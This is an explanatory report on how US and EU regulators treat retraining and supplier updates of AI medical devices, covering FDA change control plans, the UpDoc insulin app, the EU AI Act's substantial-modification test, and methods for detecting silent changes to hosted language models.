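| Description of modifications | Up to four times a year, we will fine-tune the current base model on recent messages from hospitals that already use the product. A named employee approves each release, and all hospitals get the same version. The prompt, the filters, the three urgency labels and the clinician's check of every draft stay the same. |
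| Protocol: data | Training messages come from ten hospitals and test messages from four others. Three physicians label each test message without seeing what either version answered, and the majority decides. The training team never sees the test messages. We replace them after two uses. |
| Protocol: retraining | Every run starts from the same base model with the same settings. We make at most three runs, choose one using separate tuning data, and send only that one to the final test. |
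| Protocol: performance evaluation | The candidate must label more messages correctly than the incumbent. On urgent messages, it may catch at most 3 percentage points fewer than the incumbent or the version the FDA first cleared, both overall and in each patient group we list. Its refusal rate for dangerous requests may fall by at most 2 points. Two clinicians read 300 of its draft replies, and one reply that could seriously harm a patient stops the release. |
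| Protocol: update procedures | Hospitals get two weeks' notice, with the results for urgent messages on the first page. We keep the incumbent ready and restore it if staff corrections of "routine" labels rise above a set level. |
| Impact assessment | The main benefit is fewer wrong labels. The main risk is that an urgent message waits in the routine queue. Training may also weaken refusals or make the product worse for one group of patients, and the tests above cover both. |

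The candidate from the earlier example would fail despite its better overall accuracy. It catches 20 fewer of the 82 urgent messages than the incumbent, a loss of 24 percentage points when the margin allows only 3. The company would record the failure and keep the incumbent. It might then add urgent messages to the training data and try again.

The test would need to be larger, because 3% of 82 messages is two or three messages, and a difference that small could easily be chance. The plan would also stop working when the supplier withdrew the base model, since every run has to start from it.

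Now suppose the company wants to save clinicians more time by sending replies to routine messages straight to patients. The plan does not cover this change, and the company could not fix that by adding a row. The FDA cleared a product in which a clinician reads every draft, but in the new version a patient would be the first person to see a mistake. The change resembles the one proposed for the skin lesion software, which its maker wanted to sell directly to patients. The FDA says that would bring many new risks that its change control plan did not address. The company would have to file a new submission, however good its test results were.

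### How many AI devices have plans

The FDA gives no total for change control plans in its guidance, but says that most of the submissions with plans it had reviewed were for devices using machine learning. Its public 510(k) database has a field that shows whether the agency has authorised a plan for a particular cleared device.

Even a full count of the plans would not show how much companies use them. The database shows that the FDA authorised a plan, but a company doesn't have to file anything when it releases an update under that plan. The evidence of use is in the company's own records and its notes to users.

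As for what the plans contain, the public summaries are informative, and one of them belongs to a device with a language model inside.

### UpDoc

UpDoc is a prescription app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The FDA received the application on September 29, 2025, and cleared the device with a change control plan 85 days later, on December 23. HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) reports that the company announced the product the following June, describing it as the first FDA-cleared platform of its kind to include language models that talk to patients.

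The patient can type, chat or speak to a part of the software called the UpDoc Agent, reporting blood sugar readings, meals, symptoms and insulin taken. A clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target range and the rule for adjusting the dose. The software calculates the next dose from these settings, and the Agent does not choose it. No adjustment can exceed 20% unless the clinician decides otherwise. If the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not mention, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, a consultancy's reading of the public evidence, infers that the language model turns the conversation into structured facts and passes them to these fixed rules. That seems right, but the FDA's documents do not confirm it because they never mention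 a language model.

This may explain why MedTech Dive reported in September 2026, months after the company's announcement, that no device on sale used generative AI in a regulated way. The report is consistent with the announcement if only the dose calculation counts as the regulated function. But the FDA lists the conversation service as a component of the device, so MedTech Dive's claim is at least debatable.

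The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc refers to six categories of planned change but lists five. Five is probably correct, since the company's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, also lists five.

| Planned change | Examples in the FDA's summary |
|---|---|
| Default values and clinical definitions | The target range for fasting blood sugar; the number of readings in an average; the highest dose a clinician can set; what counts as a symptom of low blood sugar |
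| Insulin products | Newly approved insulins; dosing ranges that follow clinical guidelines |
| Dosing features | Carbohydrate counting; corrections before meals; sliding scales |
| Interface | Spanish or Mandarin; dashboards; colours and icons |
| Ways to enter data | Apple HealthKit; a new glucose monitor; voice commands |

Some of these changes are not trivial. Carbohydrate counting is a new way to arrive at a dose, although the company's summary describes the category as only adding options within the dosing logic the FDA has cleared. Adding Mandarin counts as an interface change, but if a language model conducts the conversation, a new language could also affect how well it interprets what the patient says.

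The acceptance criteria are strict. Every automated test must pass. Data that arrive by a new route must exactly match what the patient would have typed, and the software must convert units without error. All changes must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose. The company did no clinical testing for the clearance, relying instead on tests of the software, its security and whether people could use it safely.

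A maker can require a perfect test score from a dose calculator, because a calculator that gives correct answers will keep giving them unless someone changes it. A perfect score is weaker evidence that a language model will transcribe patients' speech correctly. By the formula used earlier for training runs, a model that transcribes 300 spoken readings without a mistake could still get almost 8 in every 1,000 wrong, at 90% confidence. The fixed rules would then work as intended but calculate the dose from the wrong reading. The 20% limit would reduce the harm.

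Neither summary lists a new language model, further training or a rewritten prompt among the planned changes. The company would have to handle such an update under the default rule and decide for itself whether it could significantly affect safety. UpDoc therefore shows that the FDA will clear a plan for a device that contains a language model, but it is not a precedent for a plan that lets the company change the language model.

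### Whether a plan can cover generative behaviour

All six of the FDA's worked examples produce something that is easy to score, such as an alarm, a ventilator setting or a highlighted spot on an image, and none of them writes text. A critic of plans for generative products could argue that text is missing because the FDA asks for changes that are specific and that the maker can verify, and a company can't list in advance everything a retrained language model might write. It can only test for problems that somebody has thought of. The clinical model in *SafeTune* would have passed under a plan written around a medical exam, because it kept its exam score even though it lost many of its refusals.

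A defender would answer that the company only has to specify what it will do to the model, what it will measure, and which results will stop the release, and that it can do all three for a fine-tuning run without predicting what the model will write. The requirement to test behaviour the company did not mean to change is meant to catch side effects. An ordinary submission has the same weakness, because there too the FDA reviewer sees only the tests that someone ran.

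That last point is true but incomplete. A reviewer who sees the candidate's results can notice something odd and ask for another test. Under a plan, the agency asks all its questions before the candidate exists. In the assistant's plan, the clinicians who read 300 drafts are meant to partly make up for this, since they can stop a release over a problem that nobody had listed. But they work for the company, and a rare mistake may not appear in 300 drafts.

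The FDA has not settled the matter. Its August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices drew more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports assessing a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. It would be sensible to use the same two criteria to decide what a plan may include. The assistant's urgency label is risky by both measures, because it sets a patient's place in the queue before any clinician has looked. However, the label has only three possible values, and a company can count the errors. A draft reply could contain almost anything, but a clinician reads it first.

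The company could make its plan easier to defend by using a separate model for each of the two jobs, which now share one set of weights. It could then put only the labelling model in the plan, test it thoroughly on urgent messages, and leave the model that writes to patients unchanged until the company was ready to file a submission for it.

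## Deciding whether an update is a substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The company's FDA plan has no legal force in the EU. If the company also sells its message assistant there, it has to work out whether the update is a *substantial modification* under the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. If it is, the law treats the updated assistant as a new product, which needs a new conformity assessment.

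EU lawmakers adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, combines the two texts. The amendments left the definition of a substantial modification, in Article 3(23), as it was. A reviewer can apply it as four questions:

1. Is the system high-risk?
2. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the first conformity assessment?
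3. Does the change affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems?
4. Does it alter the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed?

An unplanned change to a high-risk system is a substantial modification if the answer to either of the last two questions is yes. In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) call the definition vague and say it leaves businesses uncertain. They are compliance professionals who have had to apply it, and each of the four questions does have a difficult case.

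### Whether the system is high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists such uses in eight areas, and they include choosing job applicants, scoring people's credit and prioritising emergency calls. A system can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must check under an EU safety law listed in Annex I, such as the Medical Device Regulation.

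The message assistant is probably high-risk as a medical device. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs a certificate from a *notified body*, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. The assistant's urgency label probably informs such decisions, unlike the drafts from the Dutch hospital's tool.

Annex III separately covers systems for "emergency healthcare patient triage". Lawyers could argue either way about whether this includes a patient portal, which is not an emergency department but receives some messages that describe emergencies. The answer may affect the deadline, but it makes little difference to the procedure, because a product covered by both annexes follows the device procedure under the amended Article 43(3).

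### Whether the provider planned the change

A provider plans a change by describing it in the technical documentation for the first assessment. Annex IV, point 2(f), requires a detailed description of any "pre-determined changes" to the system and its performance, and of how the provider will keep the system compliant. Point 2(g) requires signed and dated test reports, which must also cover those changes. This broadly resembles the FDA's change control plan, but the Act gives far less detail than the FDA's guidance on what to write.

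It is unclear which systems qualify for the exemption for pre-determined changes. Under Article 43(4), such changes are not substantial modifications, but this applies only to systems "that continue to learn" after release. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

On a narrow reading, the exemption covers only models that adjust themselves in use. The message assistant does not do this, since its weights stay fixed until the company trains a new version. Under this reading, each quarterly fine-tuning run that affected compliance would need a new assessment, even if it were fully documented.

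On a broad reading, planned retraining is also exempt, because the definition in Article 3(23) excludes every change that the provider foresaw or planned, whether or not the system learns in use. The request for pre-determined changes in Annex IV isn't limited to such systems either. A planned fine-tuning run would therefore not be a substantial modification, and the company would not need to rely on Article 43(4).

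Supporters of the narrow reading can object that, on the broad reading, lawmakers had no reason to exempt the planned changes of one kind of system, because all planned changes are already outside the definition. Courts do try to avoid readings that leave a provision without effect. But the exemption still has some use on the broad reading. Article 43(4) confirms that a provider can "plan" the changes a self-adapting model makes, which would otherwise be doubtful because nobody can foresee each adjustment. The narrow reading would also, oddly, give a model that changes itself every day easier treatment than one whose maker tests each version before release.

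The broad reading of the exception seems better, but it isn't settled. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 43* page gives both readings in consecutive paragraphs. One limits the exception to systems that continue to learn, and the other extends it to any change that is "predetermined and documented". The Commission notes that its summaries are not binding.

Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg, appears to assume the broad reading without arguing for it in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE. For example, he thinks a routine recalibration under a plan declared in advance is likely to fall outside the definition of substantial modification.

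The plan must also be specific. A provider that writes "we will retrain the model from time to time" in its file has foreseen retraining in the ordinary sense of the word, but Annex IV also requires it to describe the resulting performance. CERRE adds that changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. For example, a plan that permits fine-tuning and sets a minimum for urgent messages caught would cover a candidate above that minimum but not one below it, even if the company trained both exactly as described.

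Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose how much to include in the first assessment. A broad assessment takes more work at the start, because the provider has to show how the product would remain compliant after every change it lists, but it saves work later.

### Whether the change affects compliance

The requirements for high-risk systems cover risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Under the definition, a change is a substantial modification if compliance with these requirements "is affected". Recital 128 requires only that the change "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples.

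The difference matters for fine-tuning. Under the definition, the company could test the candidate, find that it still meets every requirement, and conclude that no new assessment was necessary. Under the recital, a possible effect on compliance would be enough to require one, and almost any new set of weights might have such an effect. The definition is binding, while recitals only help to interpret it, but the definition does not explain whether an improvement also "affects" compliance.

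An older source is more helpful here. Recital 128 refers to a "commonly established notion" of substantial modification in EU product law, and the Commission set out that notion in its *Blue Guide* of 2022. As CERRE summarises the guide, a modified product counts as new if three things are true:

- Its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the first risk assessment did not foresee.
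- The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
- Someone supplies the modified product to others or, where the law covers this, puts it into service.

By this test, a candidate that sorts messages better and creates no new danger is not a new product. The guide also treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. It is only guidance, but the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, makes a similar test law.

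The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, defines a substantial modification almost as the AI Act does, and the Commission has drafted guidance on applying that definition to software updates. According to CERRE, the draft's criteria are whether an update introduces new threats, makes new kinds of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. These criteria suit the message assistant well if "attack" is replaced with "error". The company would ask whether the candidate can fail in a way the incumbent could not, and whether a known failure has become more frequent or more harmful.

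Schnurr proposes criteria that the Commission could adopt for AI. Under these, an update would probably affect compliance if it added functions that create or increase risks, or if it significantly changed how well the system performs its task or qualities such as bias, robustness or interpretability. Numerical thresholds could support these criteria where feasible, along with lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial.

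He also proposes that reviewers look for changes at four levels: the model, the system around it (tools, data sources and system prompts), the safeguards, and the organisation, including who oversees the outputs.

CERRE discloses that the series this paper belongs to received support or input from member companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Its corporate members also discuss the drafts, together with regulators, EU institutions and civil society groups. Schnurr writes in a personal capacity, and the members bear no responsibility for the content. Still, companies that often update AI products would benefit from a narrow definition of substantial modification, and he recommends that routine updates normally fall outside it. His criteria set a higher bar than the Act by adding the word "significantly", which isn't in the Act's definition. However, he suggests that the Commission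 consider periodic checks on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one, and companies are unlikely to want such checks.

### Whether the change alters the assessed purpose

Under Article 3(12), the intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use" that the provider gives in its documents. Moving a system from one use listed in Annex III to another almost certainly changes its intended purpose. The answer is less clear when a customer only extends the system within the same listed use.

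In CERRE's main example, a retailer buys a tool that screens job applications. The vendor had it assessed for ranking outside candidates for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then reconfigures the tool to judge existing employees for promotion, gives it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Schnurr concludes that this is likely to be a substantial modification unless the first assessment anticipated it. That must be right, because promotion is a separate use in Annex III, nobody validated the model on the internal data, and the video feature brings new risks.

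He then gives four variants, each with one change, but does not resolve them. The answers in this table come from applying the four questions to each variant.

| Change to the recruitment tool | What matters | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses it for all its vacancies, with the same software and data | The assessed purpose covers only entry-level shop jobs, but nobody has changed the system itself | Unclear |
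| HR periodically retrains it on the last twelve months of applications | The data are of the same kind, but results may shift between demographic groups | No, if the vendor planned for this and the results stay within the plan. Otherwise yes, if the shift affects compliance |
| HR changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using the vendor's own settings screen | The vendor built these controls, so it presumably expected customers to use them | Probably not, within the range that the vendor assessed |
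| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model, and accuracy changes significantly | Accuracy is one of the requirements | Yes, unless the first assessment covered the replacement |

The all-vacancies variant is the hardest to classify. The definition requires "a change to an AI system", and a retailer that uses the same tool on applicants for accountancy jobs may not have changed the system. It may instead have broken the rule that deployers must follow the instructions for use. The risk to applicants is the same either way, but the retailer takes on all the duties of a provider only if the new use counts as a substantial modification.

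### An update that disrupts other systems

The four questions assume that the effects of a change appear in the system that someone changed. A second example in CERRE describes a hospital where this is not true. It uses four high-risk systems, each from a different vendor and each with its own conformity assessment:

- System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery.
- System B advises on the dose of anaesthetic, and is more cautious with patients that System A rates as high-risk.
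- System C raises an alarm if a patient gets worse on the ward. It reacts to smaller changes in high-risk patients, and waits longer with low-risk ones to spare staff false alarms.
- System D helps to allocate beds, partly from System C's output.

The vendor of System A recalibrates its model on more recent patients, under a plan it had declared in advance, and the model becomes more accurate for elderly people. Suppose the old version rated an elderly man high-risk and the new version rates him low-risk. The new rating may well be correct, but System C's vendor set its alarm thresholds using the old ratings, so System C now warns about him later.

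No one has made a substantial modification here, because the vendor of System A planned its change and nobody altered System C. Yet System C may now be working outside the range of inputs its vendor tested, and its performance may drop. Schnurr asks how the law should locate the modification in such a case and who should be responsible, but he does not claim to have an answer.

The Act partly helps by requiring providers to document how a system interacts with other AI systems and to monitor it after release. System A's vendor could use this documentation to list the products that depend on its score and commit to warning their makers before each update. But a vendor may not know what a hospital has connected to its product. The hospital does, so it seems the best party to rerun the tests on the whole chain, even though it has changed nothing itself.

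### What follows from a substantial modification

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4), even if only the existing customer will use the modified system. According to CERRE, the *Blue Guide* allows a company to reuse earlier tests and documents for anything the modification did not affect. This may save less work than it appears to for a fine-tuned model, because of the side effects described earlier. For example, the company would need evidence that refusals had not changed before it could reuse the old results on refusals.

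The kind of product determines who carries out the assessment. For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider does it alone through "internal control". The provider of a recruitment tool therefore decides whether its own update is substantial and, if it is, approves the update itself. Some biometric systems need a notified body. For these, Annex VII requires the provider to report any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Medical devices are assessed under the device rules.

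Anyone, including a customer, who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider under Article 25(1) if the system remains high-risk. For example, if a hospital got access to the assistant's prompt and rewrote it so that fewer messages counted as urgent, the hospital would have to meet the requirements for risk management, documentation, assessment and monitoring that previously applied to the company. According to Endal and colleagues, the maximum fine for breaking the rules on high-risk systems is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue.

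Someone can also become a provider without changing any software. If a clinic used a general-purpose chatbot to sort patients' messages by urgency, it could turn a system that was not high-risk into one that was. CERRE gives the similar case of a company that builds a CV filter on a general chat system. It contrasts this with HR staff who rank applicants themselves but use a chatbot to summarise CVs, where it finds the answer much less clear. (Fine-tuning can also make a company the provider of the general-purpose model itself, but the Commission presumes this only when the work takes at least a third of the computing power of the original training.)

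The original provider stops being the provider of that system but must cooperate with the new provider. Under the 2026 amendments, this includes providing enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and targeted access for testing. An original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The maker of the message assistant could not use this exception because its system was high-risk from the start.

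But the parties can cooperate only if they know about each other. CERRE finds no direct duty on a customer to tell the original provider that it has modified the system. The provider could go on assuming it was responsible for a product that a hospital had altered months before.

### The hospital message assistant

Suppose the company copied its FDA plan, including the tests and margins, into the technical documentation for its first EU assessment. This table applies the four questions to several possible updates.

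| Update | Planned? | Effect on compliance or purpose | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling in the prompt | No | None, if a quick test shows the same outputs | No |
| Fine-tuning; the candidate meets every criterion | Yes | Within the limits already assessed | No, on the broad reading |
| Fine-tuning; the candidate catches 50 of 82 urgent messages, where the incumbent caught 70 | No, because the plan does not allow this result | Worse accuracy and more risk to patients | Yes |
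| Replies go to patients without a clinician's check | No | Removes human oversight and alters the purpose | Yes |

The candidate from the earlier example is in the third row. The incumbent misses 12 of the 82 urgent messages (15%), and the candidate misses 32 (39%). The purpose is unchanged and the company already knew about the hazard, but the hazard is now more than twice as likely. The *Blue Guide* and the Cyber Resilience Act guidance both suggest that this is a substantial modification. A new assessment would not make the candidate lawful to release, because the assessor should reject it for missing so many more urgent messages.

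If the company had no plan, the difficult case would be a candidate update that performs well. Suppose it catches 72 urgent messages, improves on the others, and does no worse on refusals or for any group of patients. It is probably not a substantial modification under the *Blue Guide* test, since no risk has increased, but it might be under the wording of Recital 128. The company would also be deciding from its own tests, after choosing what to measure. A written plan is safer because the company and the notified body agree on the measurements before either knows which answer would be convenient.

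Trying the candidate on a few live messages first would carry legal as well as medical risk. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE notes that sending some users of an existing service to a new version could count either as research or as deployment of a modified system. The company can avoid this problem by using stored messages, which are enough to compare the two versions' labels.

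### How medical device law treats the same update

The company must also follow the Medical Device Regulation's own rules on changes. If a notified body has certified a device's technical documentation, the maker needs that body's approval for any change that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. This threshold is low, so a fine-tuning run intended to change which messages the assistant marks as urgent would almost certainly meet it, even if the run was not a substantial modification under the AI Act. The company might therefore still have to make a submission even if the broad reading of the AI Act's exemption is correct.

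The best-known guidance on changes to medical device software is MDCG 2020-3, from the Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national authorities work together. CERRE recommends it as a model for the AI Act because it combines a flowchart with examples of significant and non-significant changes. Under the guidance, a change to the algorithm is significant, while a bug fix or security patch generally is not. However, the guidance addresses whether a device certified under the EU's older device laws can stay on sale during the move to the current law, so companies should be careful about applying its answers to newer devices.

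The group's later document, MDCG 2025-6, explains how device law and the AI Act apply together. It ties high-risk status to whether the device needs a notified body, so the assistant's device class affects whether it counts as high-risk. A single conformity assessment covers both laws, with the device's notified body also checking the AI Act's requirements.

This arrangement may not last. In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the device rules and moving them from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. Products in Section B are exempt from most of the Act, including its requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on substantial modification, unless lawmakers add similar requirements to the product's own law. The proposal also provides for change control plans, much like the FDA's, which a maker would agree with its notified body. Such a plan would suit the message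 assistant better than anything now in the AI Act, because it would directly address planned retraining and the device approval the company needs anyway.

Medical devices were still in Section A at the end of July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's text, although the July amendments did put the Machinery Regulation in Section B. The amendments also gave the Commission a more limited power to reduce the AI Act's requirements for products where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must first identify these cases, by August 2027. The stated aim is to avoid duplicated work without reducing protection (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026).

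### When the rules apply

The same regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The Act doesn't clearly state which date applies to a product covered by both annexes, so if the message assistant also counts as emergency triage, the company should prepare for the earlier date.

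The duty to reassess, in Article 43, was not postponed and has formally applied since August 2026. It has no practical effect yet because lawmakers postponed both the rules that make a system high-risk and the requirements that an assessor would check.

Under Article 111(2), if a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules begin to apply, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. The Act's preamble treats "significant" changes as equivalent in substance to substantial modifications. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change, which would matter if the company sold to public hospitals.

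This gives the company an incentive to release its big changes before August 2028 and then make as few as possible. An assistant already on sale by then could avoid the Act's high-risk requirements for as long as it stayed the same, but one significant update would make them all apply at once. The company could not easily argue that it had planned the update, because the older product would never have had an assessment under the Act in which to plan it. The company probably couldn't put off such an update indefinitely, because the supplier of a hosted model eventually retires it.

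The Commission has promised guidelines that could settle several of these questions. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on substantial modification, on responsibilities along the supply chain, and on how the Act fits with other EU laws. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, summarised by the law firm Arthur Cox, but in June CERRE still described those on substantial modification as forthcoming. Until they appear, a company that plans to retrain its model should include the plan in its first technical documentation and ask its notified body to confirm in writing that the plan covers the retraining.

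## When the supplier changes the underlying model

A change control plan in the US, or its equivalent in an EU technical file, covers changes that the company makes itself. But if the supplier changes the model behind the hospital message assistant, the assistant may sort messages differently even though the company has not changed its prompt, settings or training data.

### Dated versions, silent updates and retirement

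Suppliers often offer a model under both a general name, such as "gpt-4o", and a dated name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". The general name leads to whichever version the supplier currently recommends, while the dated name leads to one particular version. Engineers call requesting the dated version *pinning*. The maker of a regulated product should always pin, because otherwise the supplier decides when the product changes.

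Pinning a model version works only until the supplier retires it. OpenAI generally gives at least six months' notice, and Anthropic has promised at least 60 days for its publicly released models. The FDA took 85 days to clear UpDoc, so a device company given 60 days' notice could have no authorised product for several weeks, even if it filed for a replacement on the first day.

Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which hosts OpenAI's models, has let customers choose what happens to a pinned version. They can move to the new version when it becomes the default, move when the old one is retired, or never move, in which case the product stops working on that date. The last choice is probably the safest for the message assistant, because staff would quickly notice messages arriving without labels but might not notice that an unapproved model was labelling them.

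A *silent update* is a change that the supplier makes without telling the customers who depend on the model. Pinning does not fully prevent these, because the weights are only one part of a hosted service. The supplier also controls the software and hardware that run the model, and often its filters and hidden instructions. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025. One sent up to 16% of requests to the wrong servers, and another put stray characters into answers. These were faults, not planned updates, but they changed the behaviour customers got from the model while its name stayed the same.

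Chishti and colleagues also cite Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. This is weaker evidence of silent updates than it seems, because Chen's team compared two dated versions, and a customer who had pinned the first would have kept it for a time. The drop also came mainly from formatting marks that the newer version put around its code, not from worse code. But a formatting change can still do damage. If the assistant's software is built to read the single word "urgent" and the model returns that word inside a sentence, the software may fail to put the message in any queue.

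### How a customer can detect a change

The simplest method is to send the model the same prompts at regular intervals and compare the answers. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) recounts that the consultancy asked the FDA in 2024 whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to catch a cloud supplier changing a model unexpectedly. (Innolitics sells this kind of work, so it has an interest in the answer.)

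Suppose the company reruns 300 stored messages every night. If an update changes the label on 1% of all messages, the chance that at least one of the 300 labels changes is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But hosted models can give slightly different answers to the same input, even at temperature zero. If 1% of labels also change from night to night without an update, a few changed labels are no evidence of one. The company therefore has to measure the ordinary rate of label changes first and set its alarm threshold above that rate. It also has to account for testing every night, because an alarm with a 5% chance of going off by accident each night would produce about 18 false alarms a year.

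A more general approach is to ask whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed tests for this in *Model Equality Testing*. The customer collects several answers to each prompt from the service, and several from a trusted copy of the model. For a closed model, whose weights the customer does not have, a sample saved at the time of approval can take the place of the trusted copy. The test then uses a score *k* for how alike two answers are, such as the number of positions at which they have the same character, and calculates

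*D = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)*

where *x* and *x′* are answers from the trusted sample and *y* and *y′* are answers from the service. If both come from the same model, answers from different sets are about as alike as answers from the same set, and *D* is close to zero. To find out how large *D* could get by chance, the tester can mix the answers together, split them at random many times and recalculate it.

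When it used an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting the various alterations that Gao's team made to models. The team then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. This matters to a hospital supplier because those services were selling the models under their ordinary names.

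*Token probabilities* are more sensitive still. Before a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word), it gives every possible token a probability. An update might lower the probability of "urgent" for some message from 0.71 to 0.64. The label would stay the same, so the nightly rerun would not detect the change, but comparing the probabilities would. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) found that average probabilities for a single token of output were enough to detect one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. But not every supplier provides these probabilities.

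| Method | Work for each check (illustrative) | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning stored messages | 300 full answers; physicians label the messages once | Changed labels, and whether they are worse | Changes on kinds of message outside the set |
| Two-sample test | 250 short answers (25 prompts, ten answers each) | A general change in what the model writes | Small changes; whether a change is harmful |
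| Token probabilities | One token for each of a few prompts, repeated several times | Very small changes to the model | Whether a change is harmful |

It would make sense to check token probabilities every hour, rerun the stored messages every night, and repeat the full acceptance test if either check raises an alarm. Even so, a hospital system as busy as Stanford's would sort nearly 3,000 messages between nightly tests.

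### A release gate run by the customer

Chishti and colleagues propose that customers who detect a change use their own procedure to decide whether to accept it. The customer first writes a "production contract", a list of measurable rules for how the model must behave. It then groups its test prompts by the kind of harm a failure could cause, and scores each group separately. Finally, a "compatibility gate" compares each score with its limit and holds back the new version for review if any group fails. In their example of a tool that writes software, more than 95% of the database code must pass its tests, all structured output must have the right format, and no code may break the security rules.

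For the message assistant, the groups might be urgent messages, label format and refusals. Scoring each group separately would have stopped the candidate that missed 20 more urgent messages.

In the small experiment behind the proposal, Chishti and colleagues wrote 25 programming prompts, covering login functions, data checks and structured output, and entered them by hand into the Claude website. They tried seven models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, and ran each prompt three to five times. Login and database functions changed little from one model to the next. Structured output varied more: Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, and Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python. Some differences are hard to call regressions. When a prompt left out some of the data, Haiku 3.5 produced a record anyway, while three later models returned an empty one for security reasons, which some customers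 would prefer.

Most of these comparisons are between models with different names, so they are not evidence of silent updates. The only such evidence is that a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, which the paper takes as a sign of a silent change to the supplier's infrastructure. Chance could explain it equally well. A model that fails a test one time in ten has about a 24% chance of passing all five runs one day and failing at least one of five the next. The paper also reports that identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another. A website may also add instructions that customers who connect their own software never receive.

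Chishti and colleagues call the study exploratory and say they set their limits by intuition. They also leave open how many runs are enough and how to tell whether a set of prompts covers the behaviour that matters.

Another practical limit of the proposal is that a gate can hold back only updates the customer can refuse. If the supplier offers a new dated version, the company can test it while the old one keeps running. But if the supplier updates the model silently, the changed model is already sorting patients' messages when the test begins. The test can then only detect a problem, so the company needs a fallback. The paper suggests adapting the prompt, among other options, but for an approved device a new prompt is another update that the company would have to assess.

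### Who answers to the regulator

In the US, the device maker is responsible for handling a supplier's changes to the underlying model, as with other bought-in software. It must evaluate the finished device and not just the foundation model, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary. The supplier may never have sought medical customers and does not need the FDA's permission to update its model.

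The rules fit this situation badly. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the FDA's quality regulation requires a maker to verify a released device again when the maker changes its design. But a generative device can drift without any distinct design change, so a maker whose supplier hasn't told it about a model change may sincerely believe it has nothing to verify.

Hospitals and doctors do not want the responsibility either. In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that groups representing them have lobbied the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because the makers are best placed to evaluate their tools. The message company is better placed than a hospital to do this, but less well placed than its supplier to evaluate the underlying model. Kellie Owens,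 a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but that in her experience they do not always do so.

In the EU, the company remains the provider of the high-risk system and must apply the test for substantial modification to its supplier's changes as well as its own. The supplier has separate duties as the provider of a *general-purpose AI model*, one that can perform many different tasks. It must document the model and give the companies that build on it enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that suppliers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to update their documentation when they release a new version of the same model.

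### The EU's one-third rule

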